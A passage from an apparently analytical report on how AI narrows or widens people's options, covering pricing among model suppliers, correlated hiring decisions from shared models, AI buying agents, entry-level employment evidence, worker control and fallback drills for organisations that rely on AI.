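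Prices have fallen much less for flagship models than for other models, and Du found no clear downward trend among them. This suggests that competition is weakest where suppliers have something that others cannot match. However, Du grouped models partly by price, so a flagship model that became much cheaper could drop into the middle group, which would hide some of the decline.

Even suppliers of an identical model may not compete closely on price. Demirer and colleagues found that a supplier lost only a modest amount of traffic when it raised its price. Borri and colleagues, using more detailed data, found no clear relationship between price and traffic.

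### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because the maker cannot take back downloaded copies. Other companies can continue to offer the model if the maker raises its prices or disappears. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 29 hosts in their data offered at least one DeepSeek model. DeepSeek dominated the requests, but customers unhappy with one host had many others to try.

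The hosts differed in speed, reliability and how much text the model could handle at once, so an application that worked with one could fail with another. These differences can also benefit customers who shop around. Li and colleagues calculated that choosing the best host for each request would have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38% compared with buying directly from its maker.

The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the less useful they are as a fallback. The executives Wang and colleagues surveyed said that the total costs of the two kinds were converging, and that where closed models still cost more, their greater capability justified the difference.

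If open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months, the lag matters little for most work. A company that was satisfied with its closed model in the spring could probably do the same work with an open-weight one by the end of the year. The lag matters more to someone who needs the newest abilities, such as a security team defending against attackers who already have them. It may also be longer for customers who can't use every model, such as a government department that bans Chinese models like DeepSeek's.

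So far, large companies have made little use of open-weight models as a fallback. Tully and colleagues estimate that open models' share of corporate use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, and that Chinese open models had only about 1%. Even if few companies use open models, their availability may restrain the prices of closed ones. But a company that has never tried an open-weight model does not know how long it would take to switch to one.

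Open-weight models can protect customers from an AI company that raises its prices or withdraws its service. But they also need chips and electricity, so a chip shortage would affect them too. Most customers do not own enough computing power to run the largest open-weight models and usually rent access from a host.

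## When many decisions run through the same model

People's options can shrink even when the number of employers, lenders or shops stays the same, if those companies start making the same decisions. Suppose the same people apply to five employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, about 3% of applicants (0.5⁵) are rejected by all five. If the employers share one model and look for the same things, all five reject the same 50%.

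The number of employers would not show this change, and neither would each employer's rejection rate, which is 50% in both cases. Supplier market shares are only a rough guide, because models from rival suppliers can also agree.

### Measuring outcome homogenisation

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a mathematical model in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can rationally choose the algorithm and still hire worse people overall than if both had used their own judgement. When the shared ranking is wrong, the second firm hires from the same flawed list instead of making an independent assessment. The paper also mentions the risk that a shared algorithm could lock particular applicants or borrowers out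 of a market.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned that second risk into a measure of outcome homogenisation:

*H* = share of people whom every decider rejects ÷ share expected if the deciders were independent

The expected share is the product of the deciders' rejection rates. *H* is 1 if the decisions are independent and higher if the same people keep getting rejected. For the five employers with a shared model, *H* is 50% ÷ 3.125%, or 16. In tests on three datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data reliably had a higher *H*. Building models on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

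*H* can look small when the loss is large. If five employers each reject 90% of applicants, all five reject 59% of applicants when their decisions are independent and 90% when they share a model. *H*, the ratio of those two shares, is only 1.5, even though the share of applicants with at least one acceptance has fallen from 41% to 10%. An evaluator should therefore report both shares as well as *H*.

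*H* can also be high even when the employers share nothing. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and each employer rejects 20% of them, while the other half are weak and each employer rejects 80%. Each employer then rejects 50% of applicants overall. If the employers judge each person independently, about 16% of applicants are rejected by all five, and *H* is about 5. A high *H* may therefore partly reflect employers recognising the same weak applications rather than using a shared model.

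### Records of real job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence from deployment. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, covering 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each position, a model recommended some of the applicants. The researchers count anyone the model did not recommend as rejected, because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all. The researchers do not know what the employers finally decided.

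Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but there were only 522 people in this group, so the figure describes about 21 applicants. The result for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people sent that many, and 10% of them got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have got no recommendation, so *H* was roughly 3. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and found that, for every number of applications, more people than expected were rejected by every position they applied to.

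Identical models explain little of this. Employers shared 42 models, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. A more likely cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache, the same poor results would be used for every application they made in that period, and similar models would evaluate those results similarly.

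Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess in their own results may be specific to centralised screening by algorithm. But the earlier experiment deliberately made its invented applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, which would produce some shared rejections even if people made every decision. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good their applicants were.

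Researchers also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models to see what would have happened if they had applied everywhere. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so everyone still had the option of having a recruiter read their application. But to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, people would need to apply to 25 related positions, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

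No comparable study of real loan decisions seems to exist. The pymetrics models were also small classifiers built for individual clients, so their records cannot show what happens when employers screen applicants with general-purpose language models.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Evidence about language models comes from tests and simulations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so employers that each buy the best model may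 end up with less variety than employers that buy mediocre ones.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate real résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the 20 firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have gotten no interview. When the firms used a random mix of language models, about 20% got no interview. All the firms were filling the same job, which probably exaggerates the overlap in their rejections, and some of the rejected applicants may have been poor fits for it.

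Correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful. *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A patient who asks ten assistants built on one model has barely asked for a second opinion.

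The later stages of training seem to increase agreement between models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten families of open models, each in a raw version and a finished version trained to follow instructions. Each model chose between two invented job applicants at a time. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Random choices would have excluded about 1% of applicants. The raw models excluded 5.6% and the finished ones 17.3%.

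Most of the extra agreement probably reflects better judgement, because the finished models gave more weight to how well applicants' skills and experience matched the job. But eight of the ten families also became less favourable to older applicants. With the finished models, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for people over 45 and 14.5% for people under 35. An audit of one employer would miss how these small biases add up across employers.

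Whether models agree too often depends on how often one would expect independent models to agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data used by Kim and colleagues, whose paper Garg also co-wrote. Once they accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

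That is not conclusive, because they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions they get wrong because of it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they hardly seemed correlated. The correlation appeared when models from other companies were added, some of which could answer the "hard" questions.

In hiring, an evaluator could avoid this problem by asking experienced recruiters to grade the applicants first and then calculating *H* separately for each grade. Suppose each of five employers rejects 80% of the weakest group. If they decided independently, 33% of that group would be rejected by all five. If the actual figure is 60%, *H* is 1.8, and the applicants' visible weakness cannot explain the excess.

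### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the example of the five employers is misleading. Employers have jobs to fill, so if three people apply for two jobs, one person goes without, whether the firms use one algorithm or two. The second firm may hire the person the first firm ranked second, because the best candidate is no longer available. A shared model therefore changes who is left without a job but not how many people are.

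In Kim and colleagues' simulations, applicants even benefited in some ways when all the firms used the same model. When each firm could hire only one person, those who found jobs got employers they liked better. The strongest candidates received several offers and could choose. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled the chance of a job with a shared model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms chose at random.

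The counting argument is correct for a fixed number of jobs. It does not apply to a lender that approves everyone above a certain score, because one lender's refusal does not free up a loan elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan accept that firms using different algorithms would hire more people than firms sharing one if each firm hired everyone above a fixed cut-off.

The argument also covers a single round of hiring. Suppose three people compete for two one-year jobs every year for six years. With a shared ranking that never changes, the same person is out of work for all six years. If the rankings are random each year, each person is out of work for two years on average. Total unemployment is six years in both cases, but the person rejected every year loses far more options than anyone typically would under random rankings. Hedden and Raghavan point out that companies change their algorithms,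 which would reduce this effect. An evaluator would have to follow the same applicants for several years to detect it.

### AI agents that choose what to buy

The same problem can arise when AI systems choose on behalf of buyers. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each chose among up to 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

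In the standard set-up, with OpenAI's model and all 20 carriers on the list, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day. The most popular carrier could not carry everyone's goods, so it turned customers away and raised its price. Agents then tried other carriers, including new ones without any reviews. By the end of the month, the top three had about 43% of first choices, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. Shippers paid more as choices spread out, with the average price rising from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units.

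With OpenAI's and Google's models, the market became more concentrated when each agent saw more carriers. With OpenAI's model, the top three carriers' share stayed between 26% and 31% when agents saw up to 10 carriers, then rose to 40% with 15 and 43% with 20. With Google's model it reached 51% with 20, while with Anthropic's it stayed between 25% and 31% throughout. Part of the rise occurs because an agent that sees three random carriers out of 20 has a 15% chance of seeing the favourite, so the agents cannot all choose it until they see longer lists. Buyers as a group can end up using fewer carriers even though each buyer has more to choose from.

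Dividing the agents among the three companies' models had no clear effect, because all three tended to choose the same carrier. Telling agents how much capacity each carrier had left cut the top three carriers' share to 29% and doubled the shippers' average gain from each load. Ezaki and colleagues describe the agreement among agents on the first day as an upper bound, since all 50 had nearly identical instructions, whereas real companies would write their own.

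Tests of shopping agents found similar crowding, but more disagreement between models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The agents never bought some brands of stapler. An update to Gemini shifted sales between products and made it favor the top row of the page instead of the bottom row. A model update could therefore cause a seller's sales to fall suddenly and sharply, even if its product and customers had not changed.

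In another simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI buyers accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Sellers in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better price.

These models are now old, and Allouah and colleagues told them that the customer had no particular requirements. When the instructions did name a budget, colour or brand, the best models almost always followed them. A shopper who knows what they want may therefore lose little by delegating. The risk is greater for people who leave the choice entirely to the agent, and for small sellers whose products the agents never pick. Companies already sell through AI assistants, but there seems to be no evidence from real purchases.

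### Variety in ideas and text

AI could improve each person's ideas while making everyone's ideas more alike. A simple index of variety is the share of pairs of people who have different ideas. Suppose ten residents each suggest a use for an empty shop. Working alone, they come up with eight different ideas, two of which occur twice. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 43 of these pairs differ, so the index is 96%. With an AI assistant, six suggest a café, three a repair workshop and one a library. Only 27 pairs differ, so the index falls to 60%.

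Suppose a town asks residents for suggestions, and because they all use the same model for help, they submit three different ideas instead of eight. Each suggestion might be better thought out, and the residents might be pleased with the help, but the best of the lost ideas may have been better than any of the three. For longer texts, researchers can use software to score the similarity of each pair and average the scores. The result depends on whether the software compares wording or meaning.

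Laboratory comparisons suggest that models produce less variety than people. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's answers did. They also cite a 2024 study by Wu and co-authors, in which one model's programs varied less than the programs it had learned from.

In the study of code, changing the prompt or the setting that controls randomness did not restore the variety. Using several models should help somewhat, since models from different companies make less similar mistakes than models from the same company, but Kim and colleagues warn that it is "not a panacea".

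Competition might also lead people to make different choices. Kim and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Raghavan in which using a different AI from one's rivals can be advantageous, even if it is less accurate. People may respond to that incentive better than AI agents do. Ezaki and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and co-authors in which players earned more by choosing differently from each other. People's choices became more varied, while the language models' choices remained about as similar as before.

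Most of this evidence concerns models working alone. People who write with AI reject suggestions, combine them and add their own experience, so their finished work may be more varied than the model's output. A fair test would randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then score the quality of each piece, the variety of the whole set and the quality of the best few ideas. If quality rose and variety fell but the best ideas were as good as before, the loss would be small for a town looking for one use for a shop, but larger for a publisher looking for fifty different novels.

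## Workers' job options and control over their work

Employment totals do not show which other jobs each worker could get. Suppose a payroll clerk keeps her job while every other firm in town stops hiring clerks. Total employment may stay the same for months, but she can no longer leave for a better offer, which gives her employer more bargaining power.

### Measuring the outside option

An outside-option index estimates what workers could earn if they left. It takes the chance that someone leaving an occupation moves into each other occupation, multiplies it by the wage there, and adds up the results. Suppose half of the clerks who leave become bookkeepers at $20 an hour, 30% become receptionists at $18 and 20% become shop assistants at $15:

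0.5 × $20 + 0.3 × $18 + 0.2 × $15 = $18.40

If firms stop hiring bookkeepers and those moves spread across the other two jobs in proportion, the chances become 0.6 and 0.4:

0.6 × $18 + 0.4 × $15 = $16.80

The clerks' outside option has fallen by $1.60 an hour, or about 9%, even if none of them has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

In *Getting labor markets right*, the economists Schubert, Stansbury and Taska built an index of this kind from data on how Americans change occupation and what other local jobs pay. Their later paper, *Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (2024), suggests that these alternatives affect pay. It estimates how much wages fall when fewer employers account for the hiring in an occupation. Going from typical to very high concentration cut wages by about 10% in occupations that people rarely leave, such as nursing and security work, but by only 3% in occupations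 that people often leave, such as bank teller work.

The index covers only people who move, so it would stay at $18.40 even if half as many clerks managed to do so. It can also fall when people gain an option. If a new job checking AI output at $14 an hour attracted 20% of the clerks who leave, the index would drop from $18.40 to $17.52, although every old route was still open. An evaluator should therefore publish the separate routes and the number of people who move alongside the average.

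Data on past job moves are also slow to reveal that a path from one job to another is closing. Early-career hiring should change sooner.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on entry-level jobs, using records from the US payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much a language model could in principle help with their tasks, and divides them into five groups.

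Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Workers over 30 in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

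The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, and a later version reported 16%. Both used a different method, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The current method gives a gap of 15% for July 2025, so the gap has since grown by four percentage points, rather than the six implied by comparison with the original 13%.

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the whole period, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. Layoff figures would not have revealed the problem either, because young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Firms hired fewer new young workers into those jobs, so the people who lost an option were mostly those who would otherwise have been hired.

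The gap is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. The adjustment may remove some of the real effect, since AI is good at much of what people learn at university.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, at 2 points between 2022 and 2024 compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources' estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both gaps exceed 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The 19% figure should therefore not be applied to the whole US economy.

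### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the fall in job postings to the sharpest rise in US interest rates in four decades. They found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, as rates began to rise and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Postings for junior and senior staff then fell roughly in parallel. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone with access to the postings data can check the dates.

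They also argue that a general hiring freeze would look like a loss of junior jobs. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or layoffs would leave it with no 22-year-olds, shrinking the 22-to-25 group by a quarter. Older groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues would age into them.

This is a good explanation of why the youngest group would shrink first, but ageing probably does not account for the whole gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in jobs that do not require a degree, where normal hiring rates differ less between exposed and unexposed occupations.

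Interest rates also explain the later data poorly. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a reply published in February, argued that rates affect overall employment but do not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. Their August update found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap almost unchanged, and that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and then fallen. The sensitivity measure is imperfect because it comes from rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected goods-producing industries.

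A working paper from the US Census Bureau, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), used administrative records to compare industries more and less exposed to AI within states. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The paper attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates. But it found that hiring fell immediately, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider implausibly fast for an effect of AI. Companies could not buy a business version of ChatGPT until August 2023.

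The hiring rate in those industries had largely recovered by early 2025, mainly because the workforce it is measured against had shrunk. A firm that once hired 10 graduates a year into a team of 100 and now hires 8 into a team of 80 has the same hiring rate but a fifth fewer openings, so an indicator of workers' options should count openings.

Earlier overhiring is another possible cause, in which case some of the decline would be a return to normal. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) shows that US technology employment grew sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30, ending about 17 points below where it started. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference,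 so a correction in the technology industry cannot be the main cause.

Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. They argue that working from home makes juniors harder to supervise and train, and that it is most common in the occupations most exposed to AI. When they examined remote work and AI separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from chance.

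Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as the payroll data allowed and still found an effect of AI exposure. Remote work and AI may also act together. The economics newsletter Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work made routine office tasks machine-readable. If so, a statistical model that separates the two causes could attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

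These young people have fewer ways into these occupations, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, because better supervision of remote staff would do little for juniors whose tasks AI now does.

### Employers with and without AI

All of these studies infer the effect of AI from the kind of job or industry. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead asked workers whether they used it. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

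On average, workers who used chatbots earned the same and worked the same hours as comparable workers who did not, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

This is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which a firm adopts AI and stops hiring juniors. It does not rule out indirect effects. If companies use AI to write their own advertisements, an advertising agency may hire fewer juniors even if it has never used AI. The data also end in December 2024, before most of the widening that Brynjolfsson and colleagues have recorded.

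| Study | What it compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed US occupations | 19% gap by June 2026 |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | Young workers in more and less exposed US industries | 12% decline over ten quarters |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | US job postings over time, by exposure and seniority | Decline began before ChatGPT |
| Lambert and Schindler | Occupations in four countries, by exposure to AI and to remote work | Little clear effect of AI once remote work is included |
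| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |

### How far to trust each kind of data

Exposure scores are easy to produce and cover every occupation, but they describe what AI could do, which may differ from what employers use it for. They also correlate strongly with other traits of office work. Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and suitability for remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

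Payroll records show quickly and accurately who has a job. But the ADP sample follows firms that existed throughout the period and includes few with fewer than ten employees, so it would miss young people who found work at new companies. Job titles were missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's other records.

Job postings can show a change in demand months before employment falls. But employers can advertise jobs they never fill, and AI makes advertisements easier to write. Results also depend on what counts as junior. Iscenko and Curto Millet used seniority labels inferred from job titles and descriptions, and found no special decline in junior postings. Lambert and Schindler counted postings that asked for three years' experience or less, and did find one.

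The requirements in job postings can matter as much as the number of postings, because a job adds nothing to the options of a beginner who cannot qualify for it. Fortune (2026) reported on an analysis by the consultancy PwC of more than a billion job postings, which found that entry-level jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly require skills that beginners are unlikely to have.

Researchers can ask executives directly what AI changed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US finance chiefs, whose answers imply that AI will reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Those at large companies expected to cut jobs, while those at small companies expected to add a few. Respondents also expected routine clerical work's share of employment to fall by more than two percentage points over three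 years, so a clerk could lose many alternative jobs even if total employment barely changed.

Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, report that US firms expect AI to reduce their hiring over the next year by 0.8% for workers with degrees and 1.1% for those without. They consider such forecasts too pessimistic, because executives cannot count jobs at firms that do not exist yet or the extra demand from higher productivity. Executives also have to guess what their firms would have done without AI, and may find it more flattering to blame job cuts on new technology than on weak sales.

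Estimates of the share of firms using AI depend on what the survey asks. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a US Census figure of 12% of large businesses in the third quarter of 2025, while Barrero and colleagues give 78% of all firms months later. The Census asked about using AI to produce goods and services, which excludes much everyday office use. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that such differences between datasets can lead to different conclusions. The low Census figure is therefore only limited evidence that firms adopted AI too slowly for it to affect hiring.

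### Where call-centre workers go

Call centres have been an important route into office work in poorer countries, and AI chatbots now answer many of the questions their staff answer. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put global call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls since at least 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

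Revelio Labs compared call-centre employment with employment in other office and administrative jobs. In middle-income countries, the two grew at a similar pace before ChatGPT was released. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or fallen while the other jobs have continued to grow.

About half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs in those countries moved into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. If pay rose by 10% for this smaller group, an average loss of about 2.2% among the half who moved into similar work would cancel the gain (0.108 × 10% = 0.5 × 2.16%).

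These figures do not show how much AI changed the workers' prospects, because people who left call centres in 2019 may have fared just as badly. Some of the movers chose to leave. An evaluator would need to know where earlier leavers went and what they earned, and ideally the same for people who left other office jobs over the same period. Data companies also rely heavily on online professional profiles, which people who drop out of office work may stop updating.

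The trade association for contact centres and business process firms in the Philippines reported that the industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, an increase of about 3.7%. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, who cites these figures in the Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), points out that hiring might have been stronger without AI, and that firms can cut some jobs while adding others.

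Both sets of figures can be right. If an American company closes a call centre with 1,000 staff and opens one with 800 in Manila, global employment falls, but Filipinos gain options while Americans lose them. AI may encourage such moves. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026), in an article on offshore call centres, that when language becomes easier to trade across borders, so does labour. The Philippine total also includes work other than answering customers. A fair comparison would cover the same jobs and dates, and track new applicants as well as existing staff.

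Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored US occupations on characteristics that help workers through a job change. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average scores. The other 10.6 million may find a job change harder. The score is a forecast, so it would be worth checking against what happens to people who do lose their jobs.

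### New routes into work

AI can also open occupations to people who previously lacked the expertise. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than comparable non-users to have changed occupation since chatbots arrived. They moved mostly into IT support and office work, which do not require formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but the switchers were too few to raise average earnings. People ambitious enough to change occupation may also be quicker to try new tools, so AI may explain only part of these differences.

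Self-employment is another possible gain, since someone working alone can use AI for bookkeeping or marketing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that applications to start US businesses remain well above pre-pandemic levels. But many other things affect that number, and some people start a business because they can't find a job.

An evaluator can add these routes to the index. In the clerks' case, the outside option fell to $16.80 when bookkeeping closed. If 20% of those leaving could now work for themselves and earn $22 an hour after costs, the index would rise to $17.84 (0.8 × $16.80 + 0.2 × $22), making up about two thirds of the loss. The evaluator should also record how much self-employed workers' income varies and whether they could go back to a job, because an average of $22 an hour is less useful to someone who earns nothing for three months.

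### Control over the work itself

Workers may keep their jobs and their other job options but lose control over how they do their work. The risk is greatest with algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, sets the pace, monitors staff or rates them. An employer could use the same language model to help support agents find answers or to limit how many seconds they spend on each call.

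Official surveys already include questions about workers' control over their work. The European Working Conditions Survey, which the EU agency Eurofound has run since the early 1990s, asks people whether they can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed of work. It also asks whether their pace depends on things such as customers, targets, a machine or a boss. An evaluator who uses the same wording in one company can compare the answers with those of similar workers across the country.

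National surveys of this kind take place only every few years, and a change in the average has many possible causes. To isolate the effect of a system, an evaluator could survey two similar sites before and after one of them installs it. If the share of staff who can choose their own pace fell by 25 percentage points at the site with the system and by 5 at the other, the system would account for about 20 points of the drop.

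Evaluators should score discretion, pace and monitoring separately. An assistant that suggests replies may let new staff handle more kinds of case, while a timer in the same software takes away their control over pace, and an average of the two could show no change. Workers may also not know that software is monitoring them, so evaluators should check their answers against a list of what the employer's systems record. Workers who strongly dislike the new system may have quit before the second survey, which would make the system look better than it was. Interviewing those who quit would reduce this bias.

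The Danish survey shows why usage figures are a poor measure of workers' control over their work. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with 93% where employers encouraged their use, supplied their own chatbot and trained staff. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported higher job satisfaction, so many probably welcomed the encouragement. But the 93% may also include workers who felt unable to refuse.

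Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. The saved time gives workers more options if they can choose to use it for something else, such as a more interesting project, but not if their manager fills it with more of the same work. A survey could distinguish these cases by asking who decided how to use the time.

The right to refuse the tool needs a similar test, because a written policy may mean little if employees who refuse lose shifts or promotions. Suppose 60 of 100 employees say they are free to do a task without AI. Twelve of them have tried, and five of those (42%) then received a warning or fewer hours. Twelve cases are too few to establish a rate, but five penalties are enough reason to investigate. The evaluator should also check whether employees can meet their targets without the tool, since nobody can refuse for long if they can't.

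## Whether institutions can still work without AI

An employer may let its staff refuse an AI system and still be unable to manage without it. Hospitals, insurers and government offices can gradually lose the ability to work without AI as experienced people leave and nobody updates the manual process. For an organisation, reversibility has four parts: how long it would take to restore the work without the AI system, what this would cost, how good the work would be, and how many staff can still do it.

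### A claims office that loses its AI

Suppose an insurer's claims office receives 1,000 claims a week. It used to employ 50 people, who each handled 20. An AI system now handles 80% of the claims, and 15 people handle the rest. Without the AI, those 15 could handle 300 claims a week at the old pace, or 30% of the total, so the office would need 35 more people to keep up.

| Quantity | Hypothetical result |
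|---|---|
| Time | 10 weeks to recruit and train 35 people |
| Cost | $280,000 for recruitment and training, then $35,000 a week in wages |
| Quality | 7% of claims decided wrongly, compared with 4% when all staff were experienced |
| Staff still able to do the work | 15 of the 50 needed |

Customers would face delays for much longer than ten weeks. The backlog would grow by 700 claims a week and reach 7,000 by the time the recruits were ready. If the office then used overtime to handle 1,100 claims a week, it would need another 70 weeks to clear it.

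Even this assumes that the 15 experienced people spend all their time on claims, but they are probably the only ones who can train the recruits. If five of them taught full time, the office would handle only 200 claims a week and the backlog would reach 8,000.

A capacity of 30% may be enough for a short outage. If 200 claims arrive in a day and staff handle 60, the other 140 can wait until the AI is working again. In a longer outage, the office could handle urgent claims first. If 250 urgent claims arrived each week, staff could keep up with them indefinitely, as long as they could identify them without the AI.

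The number of capable staff can fall long before customers notice. If three of the 15 retire and the insurer doesn't replace them, manual capacity drops to 24% while the service stays the same. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as critical infrastructure. Their minimum concerns decisive coalitions, the groups able to settle a decision, but a claims office would also need enough people to process its claims.

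### Fallback drills

An organisation can check such estimates with a fallback drill, in which staff work without the AI for a set period. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar on financial regulation, records an industry speaker's view that resilience requires frequent drills that include senior management and are more than a compliance exercise. Managers need the practice because they would have to decide which customers wait in a real outage.

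The claims office could first test working without the AI on copies of closed claims, so that a mistake would not delay anyone's payment. It could then switch off the AI for one team's live claims on one day each quarter, chosen at random because managers might pick a quiet day.

A one-day drill without AI can make the office look better prepared than it is, because people can skip breaks and postpone other work for a day. It can also make the office look worse, because staff who are out of practice may speed up within a week. An occasional week-long drill would show whether output rises or falls between Monday and Friday.

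The drop in output during a drill, which Trattner calls the "tool-removal cost", can have causes other than lost skill, as in any withdrawal test. Suppose the 15 staff handle 225 claims in the drill week instead of the expected 300. They may have become slower, or claims may have become more complicated since the office last did them all by hand. Giving staff some old claims with known handling times would help separate the two explanations.

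### Override rates and planted errors

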